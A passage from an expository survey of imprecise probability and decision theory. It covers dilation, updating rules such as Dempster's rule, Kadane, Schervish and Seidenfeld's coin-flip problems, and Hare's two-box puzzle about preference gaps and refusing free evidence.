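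They also proposed a condition that was meant to be both necessary and sufficient. Roughly, every result E should lower the probability of H for all the functions that put H near its lowest probability after E, and raise it for all those that put H near its highest. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart 2021) showed that this is not sufficient. Its credal set consists of two functions and all their mixtures. H starts with a range of 0.25 to 0.625. One result moves the range to about 0.27 to 0.83, and the other moves it to about 0.06 to 0.92. This isn't dilation, because the first result raises the bottom of the range. But the function that puts H at 0.27 after that result started at 0.625, so for that function the result counts heavily against H, and the proposed condition is met.

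The mistake was to compare each function's new probability with its own old one, when dilation concerns the range of the whole set. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample, which they had learned of in correspondence. They repaired the condition by using the set's lowest and highest old probabilities. The repaired version is correct but nearly restates the definition, so Seidenfeld and Wasserman's conditions are more useful for predicting where dilation will occur.

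The counterexample also shows that dilation can occur in one direction without occurring in the other. Learning which result occurred doesn't dilate the probability of H, but learning whether H is true dilates the probability of the first result. That probability starts between 0.25 and about 0.46, and it widens to between 0.2 and 0.83 if H is true, or between about 0.06 and 0.89 if H is false. With a single probability function, by contrast, if one event is relevant to another, the second is always relevant to the first.

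Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive Conditioning*, found that dilation does not always fade as evidence accumulates. It persists in the limit in some robust Bayesian models, which use a set of starting probabilities to check how much the conclusions depend on which one is chosen.

### Is dilation a defect?

White thinks the painted coin shows that credal sets are the wrong way to represent ignorance. Before the toss, you know that the chance of heads is 1/2. Seeing "A" seems to give you no evidence about how the coin landed, because you have no idea whether A is true, so you should still give heads 1/2. Seeing "A" also gives you no evidence about whether A is true, so your attitude to A shouldn't change. But you now know that the coin landed heads if and only if A is true, so you must have the same attitude to heads and to A. So your probability for A must have been 1/2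 all along.

The puzzle also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which requires your present probabilities to match those you expect to have later. You know before the toss that your probability for heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever side you see. According to the principle, it should have that range already, even though you know that the coin is fair.

Joyce denies that having no idea whether A is true means that seeing "A" gives you no information about the coin. Pedersen and Wheeler report that he distinguishes two ways one event can fail to be informative about another. The events may be independent, or you may not know how they interact. If heads and "A" were independent, every function in your credal set would keep heads at 1/2 after you see "A", but only functions that give A probability 1/2 do so. If A has probability 0.9, seeing "A" is strong evidence for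 heads, and if A has probability 0.1, it is strong evidence for tails. Joyce therefore calls the evidence "highly evidentially relevant", even though you can't tell whether it favors heads or tails.

Suppose a witness who either always lies or always tells the truth reports that a fair coin landed heads. The report certainly bears on how the coin landed. If you have no idea which sort of witness this is, Joyce would say you should give heads the same range of probabilities that you give to the witness being truthful. White could reply that you have no more reason to think the witness truthful than not, so your probability for heads should stay at 1/2. Their disagreement about dilation is thus largely about whether a lack of reasons either way justifies a probability of 1/2.

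This principle, called the principle of indifference, has well-known problems. If you have no idea whether a hidden flag is red, green or blue, you can't give each colour a probability of 1/2. White can answer that "red" and "not red" aren't evenly matched, because "not red" covers two colours. But then the right probability depends on how many alternatives you count, and someone with no idea about A may have no reason to prefer one way of counting them over another.

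Defenders of credal sets can answer the argument from reflection by applying the principle to each function separately. A function that gives heads 0.9 after "A" gives it 0.1 after "not A", and these average to 1/2, as reflection requires. The set has the same range whichever side you see, but the functions in it move in different directions. The reflection principle is violated only if the range is all that matters about your beliefs. That may be a fair assumption about an agent who uses gamma-maximin, since she acts on the ends of the range, so the reply does not help her with the bet on the urns.

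Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. For an agent with one probability function, the coin and the visible side are independent if and only if seeing the side leaves her probability for heads unchanged. With a credal set, the lowest and highest probabilities for heads may stay the same while those given by individual functions change. So they think the two events can be dependent, as Joyce holds, even though seeing the side is irrelevant to her estimate of heads, as White holds. They argue that an agent who knows the evidence is irrelevant to her estimate should build this into her credal set. Otherwise her probabilities dilate because her model is badly constructed, which they call improper dilation.

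This doesn't seem to help with the painted coin as White describes it. If every function treats the coin as fair and independent of A, then by the algebra above, heads has probability a after you see "A". That probability can stay at 1/2 only if a is 1/2 on every function, you give up one of those two assumptions, or you stop conditioning each function separately.

### Other ways to update

Generalised conditioning isn't the only candidate. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives that work with the highest and lowest probabilities in the set. Under Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster,

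highest p(H | E) = highest p(H and E) ÷ highest p(E).

The Geometric rule takes the lowest values instead:

lowest p(H | E) = lowest p(H and E) ÷ lowest p(E).

In each case, the other end of the range comes from applying the formula to not-H and subtracting from 1.

One of Gong and Meng's examples is the puzzle of the three prisoners. Al, Bo and Cy are due to be executed, but one of them, chosen at random, will be paroled. Al asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names Bo. If Cy is the one paroled, the guard had to name Bo. If Al is, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that Al is paroled and the guard names Bo is therefore between 0 and 1/3, and the probability that Cy is paroled and the guard names Bo is exactly 1/3. The formulas give these probabilities that Al is paroled:

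| | Before | Guard names Bo | Guard names Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised conditioning | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Generalised conditioning dilates the probability that Al is paroled. Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule keep it exact, but each moves it in the same direction whatever the guard replies, which Gong and Meng call sure loss. Suppose a bystander who uses Dempster's rule sells, for its fair price of 1/3, a ticket that pays 1 if Al is paroled. Once the guard has replied, she is willing to buy it back for 1/2, which loses her 1/6 whoever is paroled. With the Geometric rule, she would buy the ticket for 1/3 and then be willing to give it away.

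The rules go wrong here because they fill in how the guard chooses differently depending on whom he names. Whether he names Bo or Cy, Dempster's rule gives the probability that would be right if he always named that prisoner when he had a choice. The Geometric rule gives the probability that would be right if he always named the other one.

Dempster's rule can also produce unwarranted precision. In another example that Gong and Meng discuss, a champion boxer is about to fight a champion wrestler, and the agent has no idea who will win. Someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then tells her that the boxer won if and only if the coin landed heads. She has made no assumption about how the fight and the coin are related, so the highest probability of a match between them is 1, and the highest probability that the boxer wins and the coin lands heads is 1/2. By Dempster's rule, the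 boxer's chance of having won is now at most 1/2. The same goes for the wrestler, so each has a chance of exactly 1/2. She would reach the same answer if the witness had reported a mismatch. Because every possible report narrows the range, this is contraction, the opposite of dilation. White's reasoning would also suggest 1/2, but it seems strange that a coin toss should settle how likely a boxer is to beat a wrestler.

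Neither rule would help with the urns. The coin gives X a probability of exactly 0.5, so the highest and lowest p(E) are the same, and both formulas give the same range as generalised conditioning, from 0 to 1. (Strictly, both rules are meant for a narrower class of credal sets, which excludes this one.)

Gong and Meng show that an agent who updates by generalised conditioning can't learn without prior information, however strong the data. If her credal set includes every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1, then after a thousand heads in a row her probability for heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Gong and Meng don't conclude that generalised conditioning is the right rule. In their view, an imprecise model leaves out a fact needed for updating, each rule fills the gap with a different assumption, and no automatic procedure can choose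 between the rules.

Their examples don't prove that every way of avoiding dilation leads to contraction or sure loss. Henry Kyburg avoided it by using the most precise estimate available, so an agent who learned that the urn was X could keep using 0.5 as the probability of black. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that this policy conflicts with conditioning. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, add credal sets about credal sets, so that evidence can change an agent's confidence in different probability functions. They claim only that this begins to address dilation and belief inertia.

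One could instead keep generalised conditioning and rule out any credal set that is liable to dilate. *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, by Bradley and Steele, examines this option alongside changes to the updating rule. Ruling out such sets would be hard to justify in the urn case, where the agent knows that the coin is fair and that there are ten marbles of each colour, but doesn't know how the marbles are split. A credal set that didn't dilate would have to misrepresent one of these facts. Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good reason to abandon generalised conditioning, and the cases above mostly support them.

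### From wider beliefs to refused evidence

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes dilation as conflicting with Good's theorem, but the conflict also depends on a rule for choosing, because dilation concerns an agent's beliefs and the theorem concerns what she should choose. An agent who has nothing to decide loses nothing by having a wider range of probabilities. The agent who knows that each urn holds at least three black marbles does have a decision to make, and her probability dilates, but she has no reason to refuse the evidence. People can also have reason to refuse evidence without dilation, as the agent with precise probabilities does if she doubts that she will update properly.

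Seidenfeld blames gamma-maximin, which he also rejects on other grounds, for the agent's paying to avoid learning the urn. That rule requires her not to bet when the range is −1 to 3, and she pays because she can foresee this. Maximality and E-admissibility would permit her either to bet or to stay out after learning the urn, so she couldn't predict her choice from the rule alone.

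## Coin-flip problems that separate the three rules

The urn problem doesn't separate maximality from E-admissibility, since both rules let the agent either bet or stay out once she knows the urn. These two rules always agree when there are only two options, because an option that does at least as well as the other on some function is also best on that function. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) adds a third option, which makes the rules give different answers. When the paper then removes an option, E-admissibility has much the same problem as maximality.

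### Two bets worth exactly a half

The coin-flip problems use the earlier bets f and g. Bet f pays 1 in the first of two states, g pays 1 in the second, and the agent's probability p for the first state ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The problems add a fair coin that is independent of the state. Bet m gives the agent f if the coin lands heads and g if it lands tails, and bet n does the reverse.

| | First state | Second state |
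|---|---|---|
| Heads | m pays 1, n pays 0 | m pays 0, n pays 1 |
| Tails | m pays 0, n pays 1 | m pays 1, n pays 0 |

On any function in her credal set, f is worth p and g is worth 1 − p, so

value of m = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

value of n = ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p = ½.

She therefore values m and n at exactly 0.5, even though f and g could each be worth anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

Bet m is much like a bet on White's painted coin, since it pays if the coin lands heads and the first state holds, or if it lands tails and the second does. After heads, m is f, and after tails it is g, so seeing the coin dilates its value from 0.5 to the range from 0.25 to 0.75 either way. She learns which of the two uncertain bets m has become but nothing about the state, so her range for p stays the same.

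### Problem 1

In the first of their two sequential problems, the agent can buy m or n now for 0.40, which gives her a net value of 0.10. Alternatively, she can accept a payment of 0.05 to see the coin land first. She then chooses among m − 0.35, n − 0.35 and a sure 0.05. The 0.35 is the price of a bet less the payment for looking, and the sure 0.05 is what she keeps if she buys neither bet. (Buying neither at the start would be worth 0, which none of the rules permits when she could have 0.10.)

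| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now:** m − 0.40 or n − 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **After heads:** m − 0.35, which is f − 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| n − 0.35, which is g − 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| sure 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **After tails:** m − 0.35, which is g − 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| n − 0.35, which is f − 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
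| sure 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A gamma-maximin agent takes the sure 0.05 after either result, because either bet could be worth −0.10. Looking is therefore worth 0.05 to her, so she must refuse, since she can get 0.10 without looking. If she instead gets x for looking, the lowest value of either bet after the toss is x − 0.15, and buying neither is worth x. She still buys neither, so she won't look unless x is at least 0.10.

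If she refuses and buys m now, she gets 0.05 less than if she looked and then took m regardless of the coin. That holds in all four combinations of coin and state, so it doesn't depend on her probabilities.

Under maximality, all three options are admissible after the toss, so the agent may choose a sure 0.05 even though she could have had 0.10 at the start. E-admissibility rules out the sure 0.05, because the better of the two bets is always worth at least 0.15. This is the same disagreement as the earlier one about f, g and h, with 0.35 subtracted from each option.

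Maximality rules out the corresponding sure amount before the toss, when m is a mixture of f and g. Once the coin lands, m is either f or g.

If she had a second fair coin, she could make a new mixture by flipping it after seeing the first to decide between m − 0.35 and n − 0.35. This mixture is worth 0.15 for every p, so maximality no longer permits the sure 0.05, and a gamma-maximin agent chooses the mixture. Looking is now worth 0.15 to her, so she no longer has a reason to refuse. Maximality and E-admissibility still permit either bet on its own as well as the mixture, so the value of looking depends on which an agent using those rules will choose. The second coin helps the gamma-maximin agent only if she is bound by its result. If she can still change her mind after the flip, she is holding f or g again and will swap it for the sure 0.05.

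### Problem 2

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld remove n in their second problem. The agent can either buy m now for a net 0.10, or receive 0.05, see the coin and then choose between m − 0.35 and a sure 0.05. The table above gives the values if the rows for n are ignored.

Under Gamma-maximin, she again takes the sure 0.05 after either result, so she must again refuse to look. But E-admissibility now permits the sure amount. After heads, m − 0.35 is worth p − 0.35, which is at most 0.05 when p is 0.4 or less. After tails, it is worth 0.65 − p, which is at most 0.05 when p is 0.6 or more. The credal set contains functions of both sorts, so the sure 0.05 is admissible after either result. It was not admissible in Problem 1, because bet n was better wherever m was worse than the sure amount.

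An agent who follows E-admissibility can look at the coin, make a permissible choice whatever she sees, and be certain of getting 0.05, when she could have had a bet worth 0.10 on every probability function in her set. A second coin doesn't help this time, because the only mixtures available after the toss are between m − 0.35 and the sure amount, and after heads each of them is worth less than the sure amount when p is 0.25.

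Bradley and Steele compare Problem 2 to their urns. In both cases, a bet has an exact value before the agent gets the information and a wide range of values afterwards, and the only alternative is a fixed amount. The agent doesn't know the contents of the urns in one case and which state holds in the other, but the arithmetic has the same form.

### Best at every node, best on no function

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld argue that the trouble arises because E-admissibility requires an agent's choice at each node to be a best response to some probability in her credal set, but doesn't require the same probability at every node. In Problem 2, taking the sure amount after heads is best only if p is at most 0.4, and taking it after tails is best only if p is at least 0.6. So an agent who takes it both times acts as though the first state were unlikely if the coin lands heads and likely if it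 lands tails, although she is certain that the coin is independent of the state.

The mistake is easier to see in the values of complete plans, worked out from the start:

| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy m now | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Look, then m either way | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Look, sure 0.05 after heads, m after tails | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Look, m after heads, sure 0.05 after tails | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
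| Look, sure 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Good's theorem holds for each column. On every function, the best plan that involves looking is worth at least 0.15, which is more than buying m now. Three of the four plans that involve looking are best somewhere in the set. The two mixed plans are best at the two ends, and taking m either way is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Taking the sure amount either way is never best, and on every function it is worth 0.10 less than taking m either way. Yet E-admissibility permits each of the two choices that make up the plan of taking the sure amount either way.

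The urns work the same way, since no possible split of the marbles would make it the best plan to stay out whichever urn it is.

Decision theorists describe this difference as one between the normal form of a problem, where the agent chooses among complete plans, and the extensive form, where she chooses at each node as she reaches it. For an expected-utility maximiser, the two forms lead to the same choices under the conditions of Good's theorem. *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of lecture slides from SIPTA, a learned society for imprecise probability, gives another problem in which they lead to different choices. Let A be a proposition about which the agent has almost no idea, and let E be the event that A is true and a fair coin lands heads, or A is false and it lands tails. The probability of E is 0.5 whatever the probability of A. The agent can accept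 a bet now that wins $0.75 if E happens and loses $1.25 if it doesn't. Or she can see the coin and then choose between an even-money $1 bet on E and paying a fee of $0.50.

After she sees the coin, the even-money bet could be worth almost anything from −1 to 1. Under gamma-maximin, she pays the fee, since a sure loss of 0.50 is better than a possible expected loss of nearly 1. Looking is therefore worth −0.50 to her, so she takes the unfavourable bet at the start, which is worth −0.25. (The slides give −1/8, but the payoffs average −1/4.) If she could choose among complete plans, she would look and then take the even-money bet however the coin landed, which is worth 0.

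SIPTA also says this plan is the only admissible one in the normal form under both gamma-maximin and E-admissibility, but that is true only for gamma-maximin. If A is nearly certain, the agent does better by betting after heads and paying the fee after tails, which is worth about 0.25. E-admissibility does exclude the plan of paying the fee however the coin lands. Both parts of that plan are admissible once she has seen the coin, so the problem has the same structure as Problem 2.

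The diagnosis suggests a repair: requiring that some single function make all of her choices best. But a sophisticated chooser can't adopt this requirement just by choosing a plan at the start, since she treats her later choices as something to predict. To meet the requirement when the coin lands tails, she has to care which function would have supported the choice she was going to make after heads. E-admissibility as Levi states it gives her no reason to care, because that choice is no longer open to her.

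### Does Problem 1 really clear E-admissibility?

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld conclude that in Problem 1 the chance to see the coin does not have negative value for an agent who uses E-admissibility. An attractive argument for this is that she won't take the sure 0.05, and under every probability function in her set, one of the two remaining options is worth at least 0.15 after either result, compared with 0.10 for deciding now.

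But E-admissibility doesn't require her to choose the option that any particular function favours. She might, for example, choose f after both results, by taking m after heads and n after tails. Before she looks, that course is worth p − 0.35, which ranges from −0.10 to 0.40 across the credal set. If she foresees it, looking is worse than buying m now on every function with p below 0.45, so refusing to look is E-admissible. Looking is also E-admissible, because it is better on every function with p above 0.45.

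The diagnosis of Problem 2 doesn't apply here, because choosing f both times is a best response to a single probability. At p = 0.75, for instance, she should do this. She is permitted to refuse because different bets are best under different functions in her set, and she can foresee a choice that is bad under some of them.

Bradley and Steele make a related objection to some remarks in a 2004 paper by Seidenfeld. They picture the credal set as a committee whose members each have a precise probability function. Every member would favour looking if he made the later choices himself, but the committee makes them together. In Problem 1, the member with p = 0.25 wants to look and then take g, which he values at 0.40. But the committee may take f instead, which he values at −0.10, and he would then think it would have been better to buy m at the start.

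How bad the prospect is depends on how likely she thinks it is that she will choose f. Suppose she can put a number on this, and let r be her overall probability of ending up with f rather than g, averaged over heads and tails. Suppose also that her choice carries no information about the state. Then looking is worth

r × (p − 0.35) + (1 − r) × (0.65 − p).

| Overall chance of choosing f | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
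|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (f both times) | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0 (g both times) | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

If r is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, looking is worth more than 0.10 on every function, so she must look. This covers an agent who expects to take m either way, and one who expects to pick f or g at random. If r is outside that range, looking is better on some functions and refusing is better on others, so she may do either. She is never required to refuse, whatever the value of r, because f and g are worth the same at p = 0.5, where looking is worth 0.15 regardless of what she then chooses.

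So the verdict on Problem 1 is correct if "negative value" means that she must refuse the evidence. If it means that she is permitted to refuse, the verdict holds only when she expects her later choices to be fairly evenly balanced between f and g. This result is stronger than it would be for free evidence because she is paid to look, so she may be permitted to turn down both the evidence and the money.

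In Problem 2, let s be the probability that she will take the sure 0.05, and suppose it is the same after heads as after tails. Looking is worth 0.15 − 0.10s on every function, because the gains and losses on m cancel out across the two results. If s is below one half, she must look, and if it is above one half, she must refuse. E-admissibility permits any value of s, so it doesn't settle whether she should look at the coin.

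Levi's optional tie-breaker, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, can settle it, though not always favourably. In Problem 2 it selects the sure 0.05 after either result, so s is 1 and she must refuse, as she would under gamma-maximin. In Problem 1 it rules out the sure amount and leaves her with f and g, whose minimum values are equal.

These calculations require a probability for the agent's own later choice, but she may not have one if she regards two options as incomparable. Bradley and Steele note that earlier writers, including Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, hadn't explained how to use backward induction when several incomparable options are admissible later. Their own method assigns such a choice a set of values instead of a single number. Under it, too, an agent who uses E-admissibility in Problem 1 is allowed to refuse the information but never required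 to.

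## Refusing evidence and options because values are incomplete

In the coin-flip problems, the agent has trouble because she doesn't know how likely the first state is. Exact probabilities wouldn't help her if her values had gaps. In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) considers which of two gambles an agent with such gaps should take. A small addition turns his puzzle into a problem about free evidence.

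### Two opaque boxes

Suppose an agent has a preference gap between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't close it. In Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, A is a holiday in the Alps and B is a holiday at the beach. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. The agent sees the dollar go in but doesn't know which voucher is where, and she may take one box.

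| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | B + $1 | A + $1 |
| Take the left box | A | B |

Since the coin is fair, one probability function and a set of utility functions represent her. Let a and b be the utilities of A and B on any one of those functions, and suppose for simplicity that a dollar always adds 1. Then

value of right = ½(b + 1) + ½(a + 1) = ½(a + b) + 1

value of left = ½a + ½b = ½(a + b).

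The right box is worth 1 more on every function, however that function ranks the holidays, so maximality and E-admissibility both require her to take it. Doody's proof needs only that every function ranks each holiday with a dollar above the same holiday without one; the dollar's value need not be constant.

Hare's preferred rule, prospectism, is E-admissibility applied to gaps in value. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield mention a predecessor of the idea in Good's own work.

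Now suppose she can look inside the boxes first. She then chooses between A and B + $1 if the coin landed heads, and between B and A + $1 if it landed tails. She has a preference gap in both cases, so she may take the left box whatever she sees, although she would have to take the right one if she didn't look.

### Paying not to look

Suppose she can either look for free and then choose, or pay 50 cents to choose without looking. The table gives the expected utility of each complete plan under three of her utility functions.

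| | A = 12, B = 8 | A = 10, B = 10 | A = 8, B = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 50 cents, take the right box | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Look, take the right box either way | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Look, take A either way | 12.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Look, take B either way | 8.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Look, take the left box either way | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Good's theorem holds in each column, as it did in the coin-flip problems, because the best plan that involves looking is always worth at least 11. But if she foresees that she would take the left box either way, paying to avoid looking is better on every function, so she must pay, and she would pay any fee below a dollar. If she expects to take the right box either way, she must look. If she expects to take A either way, she may pay or look, because paying is better on the functions that favour B and worse on those that favour A.

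Taking the left box after heads is best only if A is worth at least 1 more than B, and taking it after tails is best only if B is worth at least 1 more than A. Both conditions can't hold, so taking the left box either way is never the best plan. This is like taking the sure 0.05 after both results in Problem 2, except that the agent's two choices there fitted different probabilities rather than different values.

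But however the coin landed, she doesn't end up with something she likes less than what she would have had by paying the 50 cents. After heads, she has A instead of B + $0.50, and she has no preference between them. The case against looking therefore depends on comparing the boxes before she looks, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality required her to take the dollar then.

### Must she take the dollar?

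Hare gives two arguments that she must take the right box. The first is that the dollar gives her a reason to take it, and she has no reason to take the left one, since each box is equally likely to hold each holiday. The second compares the puzzle with a simpler one, in which the coin puts A or B in a single box and she may take the box with or without a dollar. She obviously has to take the dollar. Her two options there give the same chances of the same outcomes as the right and left boxes do, and Hare argues that only those chances should matter.

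He also gives an opposing argument. She knows that if she looked, she would have no preference between the boxes, so it seems she may defer to her better-informed self and take either one.

Bales and colleagues think she may take the left box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an act if its outcome in every state is no worse than that of any alternative in that state. The left box passes this test. Taking the single box without the dollar fails it, because the same holiday with a dollar is better in both states. They think this explains why the two puzzles seem different.

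They support this explanation by changing the chances. Suppose A goes in the single box only if a die lands on six. She must still take the dollar. But if A goes in the right-hand box of the pair only if the die lands on six, the left box has a 5/6 chance of holding A, and prospectism permits her to take either. If q is the chance that the right box holds A, the right box is worth (2q − 1)(a − b) + 1 more than the left. If a and b can differ by up to 4 in either direction, prospectism requires her to take the right box only when q is between 3/8 and 5/8. We are certain that she should take the dollar with the single box whatever the odds, so that certainty isn't good evidence for a rule whose verdict on the pair depends on the odds.

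They also object to Hare's argument from reasons. Suppose a charity offers a man a choice of two boxes. One holds a voucher for a suit shop, the other holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and the right box also holds a dollar. A coin toss decides where the vouchers go. On heads, the suit voucher goes in the right box, and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. On tails, the suit voucher goes in the left box, and no suits are added. The man would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to anything else, and only the left box can give him that, so he should take it. But if he counts each good separately, the right box looks better, because both boxes give him the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has a dollar. The example shows that he can't always count up reasons one good at a time. It doesn't show that the left box is permissible in Hare's puzzle,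 because prospectism also recommends the left box to the man with the vouchers.

Miriam Schoenfield (2014) defended taking the left box by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. If the agent knows that the right box won't get her anything more valuable than the left, a theory on which she must still take the right box requires something beyond the value she cares about. Doody replies that some theories of rational choice already recommend options that one knows will turn out worse. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, though he knows that taking both would get him more. Doody also points out that the agent could explain taking the right box by citing the dollar, but could give no comparable reason for taking the left.

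Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the most recent defence of taking the dollar. They first attack the argument from deference. Suppose one gamble gives the agent A + $1 on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. She should be indifferent between them now, but she knows that her informed self won't be. So she can't defer to her informed self about everything, and the argument needs an explanation of why she may defer about a lack of preference.

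They then assume that "at least as good as" is transitive and that she should ignore any state in which two gambles give the same outcome (the sure-thing principle). Suppose she is indifferent between the left box, which gives her A on heads and B on tails, and a gamble that gives her B on heads and A on tails. The right box gives her that gamble plus a dollar, so by transitivity she must prefer it to the left box.

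A critic could deny that she is indifferent about which side of the coin gives A and which gives B. Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example in which she has a preferential gap between eating an apple and eating an orange, and both are better than poison in every respect she cares about. They assume she is indifferent about which side of a fair coin gives her an apple and which gives her poison, and likewise for an orange and poison. The next step uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

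| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping a fruit and poison between two states, so by the sure-thing principle she is indifferent between them. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These give the same outcome in state 3 and differ only in which state gives the apple and which gives the orange. So she is also indifferent to which side of a coin gives which fruit, even though she has a gap between the two fruits.

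Doody gives a case that is harder for prospectism. The agent can pay 10 cents for the right box with its dollar, or she can roll a die for free and get the left box on a one and the right box otherwise. She has an even chance of each holiday either way. Paying leaves her with 90 cents for certain, and rolling gives her about 83 cents on average, so prospectism requires her to pay. But she knows that rolling won't get her anything she likes less than she would get by paying, and that five times in six it will get her the same holiday with an extra 10 cents. Doody thinks she must at least be permitted to roll.

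Requiring her to roll would go too far. Francis and Gustafsson consider three gambles over three equally likely states. The first gives A + $1, B and A, the second gives A, A + $1 and B, and the third gives B, A and A + $1. The first is better than the second in state 1, the second is better than the third in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3, and in each comparison the first-named gamble is never worse. If she had to prefer whichever gamble is sometimes better and never worse, her preferences would be cyclic. (Ralf Bader tried a similar argument in 2018. Francis and Gustafsson point out that his published example doesn't produce a cycle, though he told them that the penultimate version had one that did.) Doody accepts that such a requirement is false and defends only the permission. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for the permission would equally support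 the preference, which leads back to the cycle.

Another of their examples makes it harder to reject the comparison before looking. Someone with a job offer can choose between two packages. The plain one pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery one is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the mystery package pays $10,000 less and gives five fewer days, so it seems right to prefer the plain one, even if she has no preference between it and either version of the mystery package. Competitiveness permits the mystery package because she wouldn't prefer the plain one to either version. Harvey Lederman (2023) has a consistent theory on which she can't prefer the plain package, because a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. The theory has to give up the independence axiom.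 *Hard Choices Made Harder*, which starts from Hare's puzzle, argues that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy every plausible constraint.

Refusing evidence can cost more with these packages. Suppose she thinks a day of holiday could be worth anything from $1,000 to $4,000. If she finds out which version the mystery package is, she is permitted to take it in either case. But at every rate in that range, the plan of taking it in both cases is worth at least $15,000 a year less to her than the plain package. If she foresees that she would take it in both cases, she should give up any amount of salary below $15,000 a year to choose without finding out.

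If Competitiveness is correct, she may still pay in these cases, since the outcome she gets by paying is no worse in any state. But she isn't required to, because looking doesn't lead her to anything she should have avoided. The argument for taking the dollar seems stronger overall, since rejecting it means giving up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or else caring which side of a coin gives an apple and which gives poison. Still, Doody's die shows that accepting the argument has a drawback.

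### One more option at a single choice

At a single final choice, maximality prevents an agent with preference gaps from losing by having extra options. Suppose someone adds x to her original options, O, without changing the others. If y is admissible on the enlarged menu, she prefers nothing in O to y.

Under maximality, y is admissible only if nothing on the enlarged menu is preferred to it. That menu still contains everything in O, so nothing in O is preferred to an admissible y. The same holds under E-admissibility, because every E-admissible option is maximal.

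If the graduate has only the museum's offer and then gets one from the law firm, she is permitted to take the firm's, though she doesn't prefer it. But if the museum also offers her the same job for £500 less, she isn't permitted to take that offer while the original is open.

She may still pay to keep an option off the menu. Suppose she has A and will soon be able to take B instead, but can pay 50 cents now to prevent this. If she expects to choose B, she is comparing B with A − $0.50, and she has a gap between them, so she may pay. She would then end up with A − $0.50 when she could have kept A for free. The proof about a single choice doesn't rule this out, because whether to pay is a separate, earlier choice. It does show that she is never required to pay, because whatever she would choose from the larger menu is not worse than A, and so not worse than A − $0.50.

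### Two choices in a row

Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B. If she does, she can later swap B for A − $1. Her preferences don't rank A against B, or B against A − $1, so each swap is admissible on its own. If she chose among all three outcomes at once, A − $1 would be inadmissible, because A is better. But by the time of the second swap, she can no longer have A. So a naive agent may lose a dollar without ever choosing something she likes less than what she has.

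Bales and colleagues describe an endless version of this. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, swaps B+ for A and starts again, losing ten cents each time. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, shows that prospectism permits a series of choices that the agent knows in advance will end in a loss. This does not settle whether anyone could exploit her in this way.

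A sophisticated agent does better in the simple case. If she is sure that she would make the second swap, she declines the first and keeps A. If she is sure that she would keep B, she may make the first swap, or she may pay 50 cents at the start to close trading, because she has a gap between A − $0.50 and B. She doesn't have to pay, since she can decline the first swap.

Foresight doesn't always protect her, though. Suppose she must first pick A or B, and can later exchange whichever she has for the other less a dollar. She predicts that she would make the exchange in either case, so picking A leads to B − $1 and picking B leads to A − $1. She has a gap between these. Suppose she predicts that she would pick B, and so end up with A − $1. For 50 cents she can cancel the later exchange, and she predicts that she would then pick A and end up with A − $0.50. She prefers this to A − $1, so she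 must pay to remove an option that she would be free to decline.

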